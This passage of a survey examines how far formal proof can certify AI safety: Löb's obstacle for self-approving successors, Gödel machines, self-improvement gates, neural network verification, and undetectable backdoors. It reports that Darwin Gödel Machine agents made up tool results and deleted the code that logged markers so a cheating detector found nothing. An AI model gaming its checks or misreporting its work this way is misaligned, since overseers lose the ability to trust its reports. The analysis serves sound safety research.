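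This works whenever a computer can recognise a forbidden action before it happens. It doesn't work for termination, because no interpreter can always recognise that a program will run forever. A time limit would guarantee that the program halts, but it might cut off a run that was about to return the right answer, and then the program would no longer do the same job.

### Does complexity put safe behaviour beyond proof?

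Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that a verifier cannot certify all safe behaviour once the behaviour is complex enough. Hasan encodes a single interaction with an AI system as a string x, which contains the input, the output and a policy, such as avoiding collisions or keeping a minimum stopping distance. The statement P(x) means that the output complies with the policy on that input.

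The main theorem is that a sound theory cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" once n is large enough, where P(x) means that x complies with the policy and K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. This is true, but the proof does not depend on the policy. Chaitin's theorem already shows that the theory cannot prove "K(x) > n" for large n, so the theory cannot prove that statement combined with any other. The main theorem would still hold if "x complies with the policy" were replaced by "x has an even number of digits".

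Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. That doesn't follow, because a verifier needs to prove only P(x) to certify compliance, not that x is complex.

For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The policy requires the nearest obstacle to be further away than that. The input gives the distance to the obstacle as 60 metres and also contains a million bits of patternless camera noise. The noise makes the string x extremely complex, and no ordinary theory can prove how complex it is. But proving compliance only requires showing that 60 is greater than 40, which doesn't depend on the noise.

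The same is true of any policy that an algorithm can check. If x complies, the algorithm's calculation on x ends in "yes", and a theory with a little arithmetic can turn that calculation into a proof. So every compliant interaction, however complex, has a proof. Hasan assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed fraction of all strings of that length comply. The braking example can satisfy this assumption because the noise can be anything.

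Hasan's conclusion holds for some policies that no algorithm can check, such as one requiring the output to be a program that never halts. But it holds because of the halting argument at the start of this section, and complexity is a poor guide to which programs can't be proved safe. Adding a million random digits as a comment to a program that obviously runs forever makes it far more complex, but it still obviously runs forever. The 215-state machine fits in half a kilobyte, yet ZF can't prove that it never halts.

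Hasan sensibly recommends that each output come with a proof of compliance that a checker can verify. Cryptographic methods can make such proofs short and quick to check. But this would not help if complex compliant outputs really had no proofs. It works for policies like stopping distance because an algorithm can check whether an output complies with them.

### Can people prove what a trusted verifier cannot?

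Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that an AI system cannot be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume it is safe. They call it an AGI if it has at least some chance of solving each problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

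Their main example is a verifier A that is meant to decide whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it halts on every input. The simplest version of their argument uses the adversarial program from the previous section, changed to loop forever instead of deleting files if A approves it. If A is safe and always finishes, a person can prove that the program halts, but A can't certify it.

To cover verifiers that don't always finish or that make random choices, Panigrahy and Sharan use a program G that doesn't run A. G receives a program P and a text that is supposed to be a record of A examining P. It checks each step of the record, which always takes a finite time. If the record is genuine and ends in "well-behaved", and P accepts inputs of this kind, G runs P on the same two inputs and returns a changed version of P's output. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is safe, G always halts,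 because it runs P only when A has correctly found that P always halts.

Now suppose there were a record in which A found G well-behaved. Given its own text and that record, G would have to return a changed version of its own output, which is impossible. So a safe A never certifies G. (Panigrahy and Sharan state this step without the condition that A is safe, but the condition is necessary. A verifier that calls every program well-behaved will say the same of G, and G will then call itself forever on that input.)

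The human proof that G halts relies on trust because it assumes that A is safe. The proof needs this assumption because G would fail to halt if A wrongly certified it. Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to rest on mathematical proof, testing or both. If people trust A because it has classified a million programs without a known mistake, their proof that G halts is only as reliable as that record, although it qualifies as a provably correct solution under the definition of AGI.

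The verifier A could follow the same reasoning as far as "if A is safe, then G halts". It can't then answer "well-behaved", because that answer would make A unsafe. The set-up allows A to answer only "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". If A could also give the conditional statement, it would give people as much information as their own proof does, and those who trust A could conclude that G halts. The next section discusses Löb's theorem, which concerns how far a system can rely on its own soundness.

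A different AI system that assumes A is safe can certify G, as people can, though it will fail on the corresponding program built around itself. A person can also be in A's position. For example, a program might loop forever if Alice certifies that it halts, and halt otherwise. Alice can't certify that it halts without being wrong, but colleagues who trust her never to certify anything false can see that it does.

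Panigrahy and Sharan compare G to a chess position that most players can solve but a supposedly general AI system cannot, though they say they are not reviving John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that human mathematical insight exceeds that of any machine. Unlike a chess position, which is the same for every player, G contains the rules by which A works and would be a different program for a different verifier. A developer whose verifier answered "don't know" about G could therefore ask another verifier that both of them trust.

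Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning problems in which a program determines which state each move leads to, and for finding a path through a network. They also prove similar results for verifiers that give a probability of halting instead of a definite answer.

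## Can a system prove that its own successor is safe?

A system can often prove that a particular successor is safe by examining the successor's code. It has difficulty when both systems reason in the same formal theory and its only argument is that the successor will take only actions the successor has proved safe. The difficulty comes from Martin Löb's 1955 theorem, which extends Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

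### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

The notation □X means that the theory T proves X. T can express this statement if it includes some arithmetic. T is consistent if it doesn't prove 0 = 1, or in symbols ¬□(0 = 1). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent T of this kind can't prove ¬□(0 = 1).

The proof uses the sentence G from Gödel's first theorem, which in effect means "this sentence cannot be proved". T proves G ↔ ¬□G, where □G means "T proves G". If T proved G, it would also prove □G, because any proof in T can be checked within T. But T would also prove ¬□G, which contradicts □G, so a consistent T doesn't prove G. This argument can be carried out inside T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G has no proof". Since "G has no proof" is equivalent to G, a T that proved its own consistency would also prove G, and would therefore be inconsistent.

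Löb's theorem, as *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it, is

if T ⊢ □X → X, then T ⊢ X,

where ⊢ means "proves". The statement □X → X means that if T proves X, then X is true. One might expect T to prove this for every X, but T proves it only when it also proves X outright.

To see why, suppose T proves □X → X but not X. Then adding ¬X to T gives a consistent theory. In the new theory, ¬X and □X → X together imply ¬□X, which means that T doesn't prove X. This is equivalent to the new theory being consistent, so the new theory proves its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out.

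### The obstacle for successors

Suppose system A takes an action only after proving in a theory T that the action is safe. A is deciding whether to build B, a faster system that follows the same rule and also uses T.

A system can't work out everything its successor will do, since the successor is worth building partly because it will find things the original would not. The article *Vingean reflection* compares this to the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make against Garry Kasparov, but they understood its search well enough to believe that it would try to win. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how a system can reason reliably about later versions of itself, which may be far more intelligent.

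A must therefore reason about all of B's possible actions at once. From B's code, A can prove that if B takes an action b, then □safe(b). To conclude that b is safe, A also needs

□safe(b) → safe(b), for every action b.

By Löb's theorem, a formal theory T can prove "if T proves that action b is safe, then b is safe" only if T already proves that b is safe. If T proved this statement for every b, it would prove that every action is safe, including deleting all files.

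A can easily prove that deleting all files is unsafe, for example, but it still can't prove that B will never do it. B would delete the files if it found a proof in T that doing so was safe. Such a proof exists only if T is inconsistent, and T can't prove its own consistency.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They wanted "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats. The straightforward design fails even if B is an exact copy of A, because A acts on proofs in T but can't prove that another system that does so will be safe.

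### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to give the first system a stronger theory. This theory, T<sub>1</sub>, consists of T<sub>0</sub> plus, for every statement X, the assumption that X is true if T<sub>0</sub> proves it. Logicians call such an assumption a reflection principle. A system that reasons in T<sub>1</sub> can approve a successor that reasons in T<sub>0</sub>. Repeating the step gives T<sub>2</sub>, T<sub>3</sub> and so on. A system that starts with T<sub>100</sub> can have a hundred generations of successors, but each must use a weaker theory than the one before, and the last can't approve a successor in this way.

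Parametric trust, also from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work, replaces the number of remaining levels with an unspecified number κ. Each system treats proofs at level κ − 1 as reliable, and the argument has to work whatever κ is. Every system in the chain can then have the same text, and nobody has to choose the starting level in advance. But κ still drops by one each time, so any particular value supports only finitely many successors.

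Theories that allow trust to continue forever have a different weakness, which Yudkowsky described in 2013 as the procrastination paradox. Suppose a system must press a button at some point. If it can prove that its successor will get the button pressed, it may leave the job to the successor. Each successor can reason the same way, so the button may never get pressed.

Nik Weaver's reply, *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), suggests forbidding the successor to act and using it only to find proofs. If the successor finds a proof of safe(b), A can prove safe(b) itself by checking that proof, so A doesn't need to assume that everything the successor proves is true. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

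It is also possible to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists three conditions that lead to Löb's theorem once sentences can refer to themselves:

- If the system proves X, it also proves □X.
- If □(X → Y) and □X, then □Y.
- If □X, then □□X.

The standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle, and the paper proposes two replacements that avoid it. But the replacements model knowledge and belief rather than provability in T. If □ means that an ordinary proof checker would accept some proof in T, all three conditions hold whether or not the designer wants them.

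Other researchers have dropped the requirement of proof. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. The paper sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would approve similar successors. That may be a better model of how a real system would decide, but a successor's high expected utility doesn't prove that it is safe.

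### Proofs about one successor

The obstacle arises only when the argument for B's safety depends on the truth of what B proves. If B's code has no way to change the disk, A can prove from the code alone that B never deletes a file, no matter what B proves or which theory it uses.

The same is true if B uses a calculation to test each action. Suppose B drives a car and accelerates only after computing that the nearest obstacle is more than 40 metres away. Without knowing where B will drive, A can prove that whenever this calculation returns "yes", the recorded distance is greater than 40 metres, because this is an ordinary theorem about a short program.

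Limiting the length of B's proofs also removes the obstacle in principle. For any particular X and n, T can prove "if X has a proof of at most n characters, then X is true". If such a proof exists, T proves X directly. Otherwise, T can confirm that there is none by checking every text of at most n characters, though that search is far too slow to use in practice.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a system that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Its initial software consists of a proof searcher and a program that interacts with the environment. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the environment and the utility function, typically the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's life.

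The searcher runs programs that generate proofs, giving more time to those with a higher probability under its initial settings. These programs can also propose a replacement for the machine's software. The machine switches to the replacement once it proves a "target theorem", which states that switching now will bring more utility than keeping the current software.

If the machine leaves its software as it is, it keeps searching for other rewrites, so the theorem also implies that making the rewrite is better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber therefore calls these rewrites globally optimal. The machine uses its current utility function to evaluate each rewrite, including its effects on later rewrites. Everitt (2016) concludes in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if an agent evaluates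 the future this way.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. Suppose one axiom is that pressing a certain lever always brings a reward, when in fact the lever can break. The machine could prove that it should replace all its software with a loop that presses the lever. It would then keep pressing after the lever broke, with no code left to detect the problem.

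The lever comes from Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof. If pressing it forever brings the maximum reward, a short argument shows that the machine should start pressing it immediately. The successor is a simple loop, so the machine can prove what the loop will do, and Löb's theorem does not block the proof.

Schmidhuber's other example is doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, which he suggests may be easy to prove worthwhile. This looks harder, because the successor still has a proof searcher and will rewrite itself again when it finds a suitable proof. Finding proofs sooner helps only if the rewrites they support are good, and the machine can't prove in general that they will be. It would need some other argument, such as a limit on how much harm any later rewrite could do. Schmidhuber writes that a proof of a target theorem automatically covers all the later modifications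 that the rewrite affects. That is correct, but having to cover them also makes the proof harder to find.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* doesn't report a working system, and according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), implementing one wasn't feasible until powerful language-model agents appeared.

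### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof requirement in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, a new testing tool could confuse a coding agent whose other tools work differently, even though the addition might seem certain to help.

Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with fixed weights and a small Python program around it. The program gives the model a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system chooses an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent examines logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on coding tasks and archives it if it runs and can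 still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

A run lasted 80 rounds. Of the two benchmarks, SWE-bench has tasks that require changes to real Python projects, and Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages.

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench subset | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used during the run | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
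| Polyglot, after a run on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after a run on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The drop from 38.0% to 30.7% on Polyglot is unsurprising, since picking the best of many agents on 50 tasks partly selects for luck. But much of the improvement carried over to a different benchmark or model. A programmer might also have made many of the changes, such as replacing a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file, or trying a task several times and selecting the best attempt.

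Two comparison runs did worse, one in which the agent making the changes never improved and one that kept only the latest working agent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected them and ended that lineage.

Zhang and colleagues also report that their model sometimes made up a tool call and its result, for instance that all the tests had passed. They ran the system for 150 rounds to reduce this behaviour. To detect it, they had the program insert markers whenever it really used a tool, and looked for copies of those markers in the model's text. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector no longer found anything. Another agent scored 1.67 without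 cheating. Agents cheated this way more often when they could see the detection code.

Requiring a proof would not have prevented this if the proof had to show that the score would rise. The score did rise, and a Gödel machine with that score as its utility function could have accepted the same change.

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change. The agents couldn't modify the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

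Later systems have mostly extended the search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Hyperagents and the slightly older Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share their experience.

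### Gates that judge improvement

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study automatic gates for such updates, which are programs that always halt and either accept or reject a proposed new version. They prove that no such gate can accept all real improvements and nothing else. Their counterexample is an update that performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, much like the adversarial programs in earlier sections. They acknowledge that for gates that judge one update at a time, this result is close to Rice's theorem.

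They also consider an easier task, in which the gate receives a list of proposals and only has to find one improvement, if the list contains any. This is impossible too. Suppose every proposal but one is the current program, and the remaining one performs well if and only if the gate doesn't choose it. If the gate chooses that proposal, it has accepted a bad update, and otherwise it has missed the only good one. Random choices don't help a gate that must judge each update with an error rate of at most one third, because a deterministic program could try every sequence of coin tosses and take the majority verdict.

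If the gate runs each program for a limited time and considers a limited number of proposals, it can find every improvement in the score it measures. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the measured score while lowering the true score. For example, each update might make the program solve one more task in the test set and fail two more outside it.

### Does safety survive the next modification?

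Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can tell whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. In his model, a computable rule turns each program into its next version, and programs that behave alike have next versions that behave alike. He assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never returns anything is unsafe and has an unsafe next version. No algorithm can then decide, for every program, whether the current and next versions are either both safe or both unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem, because this property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't.

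Gumbau Mezquita infers that the question remains undecidable when we know that the current version is safe, but his own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, a program counts as safe if it returns an answer on every input, and the next version returns an answer only on input 0, if at all. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always prints "no" is always right. The undecidable part is whether the current version is safe.

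The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose the next version, on any input, runs the current version on 0, 1, 2 and so on until one of those runs returns 1. Let the current version be the function that returns 1 on input n if a program p stops within n steps, and 0 otherwise. This function is safe, but its next version returns an answer if and only if p halts, and no algorithm can decide for every p whether it halts.

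Gumbau Mezquita claims that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing. The following rule meets all his conditions and refutes this claim. Each new version first runs the current version on input 0. If the result is 0, the new version loops forever. Otherwise, it runs the current version on the input it was given and adds 1 to the answer. Under this rule, a program that always returns 0 becomes unsafe because its next version loops forever. But a program that always returns 1 turns into one that always returns 2, then 3, and its behaviour never stops changing. A short proof by induction still shows that every version returns an answer.

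### When every modification must carry a proof

Suppose a fixed gate installs a new version only if it comes with a proof, in a sound theory, that the version is safe. If the first version is safe, every later version is safe, however much its behaviour changes. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem no longer applies, because an unsafe version can never follow a safe one. The gate can check the text of each proposed version before running it, so there is no need to predict how the system will change.

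Gumbau Mezquita objects that under this arrangement the system must halt during the check, and that the check has no general guarantee of correctness. But the current version already has a safety proof, so it can keep working during the check. The check is also sound if the theory is sound and the checker works. It is incomplete, though, so the system may never find another version that it can prove safe.

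He also argues that supervising one AI system with another leads to an endless regress, because each supervisor must be as general as the system below it and may also modify itself. A proof checker doesn't need to be general or modify itself, so it can remain a small, fixed program, although people still have to trust it.

Löb's theorem still limits what the system can prove about its own future. A person who believes that T is sound can conclude that every later version will be safe. The system can't reach that conclusion in T by the same argument, because it would have to prove in T that any program T proves safe really is safe. The system doesn't need this general conclusion, because the gate only has to check one proof about one program at a time.

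This works only if the gate is outside the part of the system that can change. If each new version brought its own gate, a proof that the version is safe would have to cover everything its gate might later install, and the obstacle would return. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar option, an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate the rest and halt it.

A faster checker can replace the gate's current one if T proves that X is provable in T whenever the new checker accepts a proof of X. This is a claim about a particular program, and proving it doesn't require T to prove its own soundness. A checker that accepted proofs in a stronger theory generally couldn't pass this test, so someone outside the system would have to decide whether to trust the additional axioms.

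## How much can be proved about a neural network?

Automatic tools can often prove that a network's output stays within stated bounds for every input in a small region. This works for many small networks and some large ones, but not for anything like a modern language model.

The proof for `abs` followed the program's text, with one case for each branch. A trained network has no such text, so its specification usually describes only inputs and outputs. The best-studied property is local robustness. A network that correctly classifies a photograph as a cat is robust at that photograph if it also classifies as a cat every picture made by changing each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 2. There are too many such pictures to run the network on each one, so a proof has to cover them together. The proof doesn't need a definition of "cat", because a person supplied the label and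 the property is only that the answer stays the same.

### A network with two neurons

Let y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU(z) means max(0, z). As x goes from 0 to 2, y rises to 1 and then stays there. We want to prove that y is never more than 1 on this range.

Interval bound propagation, the method that takes the least computation, tracks only the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity. Since x is between 0 and 2, so is ReLU(x). Since x − 1 is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) is between 0 and 1. So y is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is true but too weak, because it combines the largest value of the first neuron, which requires x = 2, with the smallest value of the second, which requires x ≤ 1.

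Splitting the range at x = 1 solves the problem, because each neuron then stays on or off throughout each half. Below 1, the second neuron is off, so y = x, which is at most 1. Above 1, both neurons are on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Simplifying the formula before bounding it is necessary, because interval arithmetic alone would still give an upper bound of 2 for the upper half.

This example can also be proved without a split. A method called CROWN encloses each undecided neuron between straight lines. ReLU(z) is never less than λz for any slope λ between 0 and 1, so y ≤ x − λ(x − 1). On our range, the upper bound on y is 2 when λ = 0, 1.5 when λ = ½, and exactly 1 when λ = 1. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*.

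If x can also be negative, say from −1 to 2, straight lines are no longer enough. The first neuron is now undecided too, and the best line above it is ⅔(x + 1). The best slope for the second neuron is then ⅔, which gives a bound of 4/3. Splitting the range at x = 0 fixes this, because y is 0 below the split and the previous argument works above it.

The leading verifiers first compute bounds for the whole region. If those are too weak, they split the region, or split on whether one neuron is off or on, then compute bounds for each part and repeat. This method, called branch and bound, is sound at every stage. For ReLU networks it is also complete, given exact arithmetic and enough time, because the splitting eventually fixes every neuron's state, which makes the network linear on each part.

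### Why the cost can explode

Each undecided neuron can be off or on, so k of them can give up to 2<sup>k</sup> parts. With 100 undecided neurons, there can be up to about 10<sup>30</sup> parts, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to check that many. Smaller regions are easier to check because they leave fewer neurons undecided.

Good bounds often avoid most of the splitting, but probably not always. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. Proving the property means showing that no such input exists.

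Verifying neural networks is hard in general because a network can encode a logical formula. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. A clause such as "a or not b or c" becomes a neuron ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c), which is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Setting every variable to ½ could also make this output 1, so a second output adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, which is 0 only if each one is 0 or 1. The specification is that no input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. It holds if and only if the formula has no solution, so a fast verifier for all networks could also quickly determine whether any such formula has a solution.

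Many cases are still easy. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on ACAS Xu, prototype networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs describing the positions and motion of the aircraft. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks within a time limit of under two minutes per question.

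### The 2026 competition

That figure comes from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools competed. Each question gave the tools a network, a specification and a time limit, and a tool could answer that the property holds or produce a counterexample. The main track had 3,373 questions, with an average time limit of about 140 seconds.

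The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. Only 1,982 of the answers were proofs, and the rest were counterexamples. A third of the answers came from one benchmark with a network of about 4,000 parameters. Without that benchmark, the share settled falls to 91 per cent.

| Task | Parameters | Questions | Proved by the winner | Refuted by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
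| Aircraft turning advice | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 network | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to prove things about it. The largest network in the table has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner proved every property of it, though some allowed only one pixel to change. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, most of whose weights are +1 or −1.

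These shares also don't describe ordinary inputs, because the people who set the questions often removed the easy ones. Image classifiers trained to be easy to certify are a better guide. One classifies 83.5 per cent of test photographs correctly. When colour values could change by up to 2, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer stayed correct for 66.0 per cent of all the photographs. It reached no verdict within 1,000 seconds for another 6.6 per cent. In the remaining 11 per cent or so that the network classifies correctly, a tiny change produces a mistake. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 classifies only 57.2 per cent correctly, with 35.5 per cent certified.

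Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A verdict that a property holds is harder to check, because the competition doesn't require tools to output a proof. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a longer-term goal. For now, trusting the verdict means trusting the tool, and eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, the fourth-place tool gave 94, and an early prototype gave 955.

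In the vision-transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties, compared with the winner's 123. The organisers could not refute this. The benchmark's builders had already discarded the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "holds" would probably have scored just as well. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the track, which casts doubt on the claim but doesn't disprove it.

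Vibecheck came second. Two people created it over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It settled 3,108 questions, and none of its answers were marked incorrect. That record is good evidence that Vibecheck is sound, but it comes from testing. The verifier is itself an AI-written program, and nobody has proved it correct.

### Language models

VGG-16 is slightly larger than the smallest version of the 2019 language model GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. But language models use attention, which multiplies together quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines enclose a product less tightly than they enclose a ReLU. The competition's vision transformers, which also use attention, have two or three layers and classify only about 60 per cent of images correctly.

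Memory is another obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed nearly 27 gigabytes to bound one network with a single wide hidden layer. Sharing the computation between two processors halved this, but in deeper networks their method had to use intervals for some neurons. This changed the bounds by about 5 for a four-layer network and by more than 700 for a six-layer one. A second method, which shares only the storage of the weights, left the bounds unchanged but saved less memory.

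Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, report what they believe to be the first end-to-end verification of a model with 124 million parameters. They ask, for instance, whether a given part of GPT-2 keeps attending to the same word when the numbers that represent the input words change slightly. They have a full proof for the model's first layer, and it reveals a difference between two attention heads that inspecting single inputs misses. Earlier researchers had given both heads the same role, detecting repeated words. Under one small perturbation, however, they certified the first head's behaviour for every prompt and the second's for under 2 per cent of prompts.

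The guarantee is weaker across several layers. Zhang and colleagues estimate the error of their approximation by sampling and multiply it by a safety factor, usually 1.5 or 2. They describe the results as sound, and 450 attempts to find a counterexample failed, but a sampled estimate can miss the worst case, so the results aren't proofs in the sense used here. The certified regions are also tiny. They allow changes only 3 to 7 per cent as large as the change needed to turn one word fragment into its nearest neighbour, so they probably contain no text other than the original.

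GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about 1,400 times as many as this version of GPT-2. Even a better verifier would need a property to verify, and nobody has written one down for open-ended tasks.

In theory, what can be proved about a neural network depends on how one idealises it. Several researchers have shown that transformers with unlimited precision or unlimited working space can simulate any Turing machine, as Agarwal (2026) notes in *No Certificate for Alignment*. For such models, questions about behaviour on all inputs are undecidable by Rice's theorem. Real hardware, however, stores each number in a fixed number of bits. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) proves that an algorithm can decide whether any input makes a transformer with fixed-width arithmetic accept, even if inputs can be arbitrarily long. With a fixed number of bits, the model's representation of position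 must eventually repeat.

Deciding this is NEXPTIME-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can handle every case, even if P equals NP. If the input length is also fixed, the problem is finite, but there are about 10<sup>4814</sup> different inputs of GPT-2's maximum length.

### Rounding errors

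Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, so a proved bound can fail in practice. In the two-neuron network, y is at most 1 for every real x, not just for x between 0 and 2. But 32-bit floating-point numbers have only 24 significant binary digits, so just above 16,777,216 they can represent only even numbers. If x is 16,777,218, then x − 1 is odd and rounds to 16,777,216, so the network returns 2.

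That input is unrealistically large, but the problem also occurs with ordinary ones. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard constructed images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had declared the network robust on them. Their images were close to altered versions of the test photographs, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found such failures within the certified distance of unaltered test images.

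Rounding can also affect the verifier's calculations and make the certified region look larger than it is. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) treats both sources of error and formalises its theory in the proof checker Rocq. It also describes backdoors triggered by the machine running the network rather than by the input. Processors can add numbers in different orders, which can change the result slightly, so a network could behave well on the computer used to verify it and badly on another.

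The competition's organisers now run every counterexample in one fixed software environment. A counterexample is correct if its output violates the specification with no tolerance. If the output comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still gets full points, but tools that gave the opposite answer aren't penalised. This rule seems to have affected the results for a cruise-control network. The winner proved 34 of the 50 properties and refuted 16, while two other tools refuted 17, and none of the three lost points. So for at least one property, a proof and a counterexample were both accepted.

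### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient test based on running the model can detect it. For certain training methods that use random features, the backdoor stays undetectable even to someone who can read all the weights and the training data.

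This limits proof as well as testing. For those training methods, an efficient, sound verifier can certify almost no honestly trained networks as free of such backdoors. A sound verifier never certifies a network that has one, so if it certified a reasonable share of the honestly trained networks, running it would help to tell the two kinds apart, which the theorem rules out.

A verifier that takes exponential time could still succeed. The theorem also covers only what someone can learn from the network and its training data, and the dishonest trainer must control the random numbers used in training. A recipient who supplied those numbers and could check that the trainer used them would be in a better position.

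### Agarwal's two impossibility claims

Like Gumbau Mezquita, Agarwal argues that no procedure for certifying AI alignment can be sound, complete and fast, if alignment means correct behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. She presents two theorems as independent reasons. The first relies on the complexity results above, and the second on the fact that a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs.

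The first theorem is largely right. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time verifier for ReLU networks can be both sound and complete, at least for specifications of the kind that Katz and colleagues studied. But the theorem is too broad in covering every non-trivial property of behaviour, since running a network once is enough to check whether it outputs 1 on input 0. The part about undecidability doesn't apply to deployed language models with fixed context windows and finite precision, as Agarwal acknowledges.

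The second theorem doesn't hold as stated. Its proof assumes that a verifier learns about a network only by running it on chosen inputs. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the network itself, and a verifier that can read the weights can cover infinitely many inputs in a single proof, as in the two-neuron example.

In Agarwal's main example, a classifier with threshold θ outputs 1 on every input above θ and 0 on the rest, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier that reads θ can compare it with 0.05, and one that can't read θ can settle every case except θ = 0.05 with a single test at 0.05. Agarwal argues that no finite set of test inputs can separate θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06, because all the tests might lie outside the gap between them. Her lower bound on the number of aligned systems that a tester must reject rules out the test at 0.05 only by choosing the boundary after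 the tester has chosen the inputs.

The claim that the two barriers are independent fails for the same reason. Agarwal writes that the second would remain even if P equalled NP, but a polynomial-time algorithm could then decide from a ReLU network's weights whether a region contains a counterexample, without running the network on every input in it.

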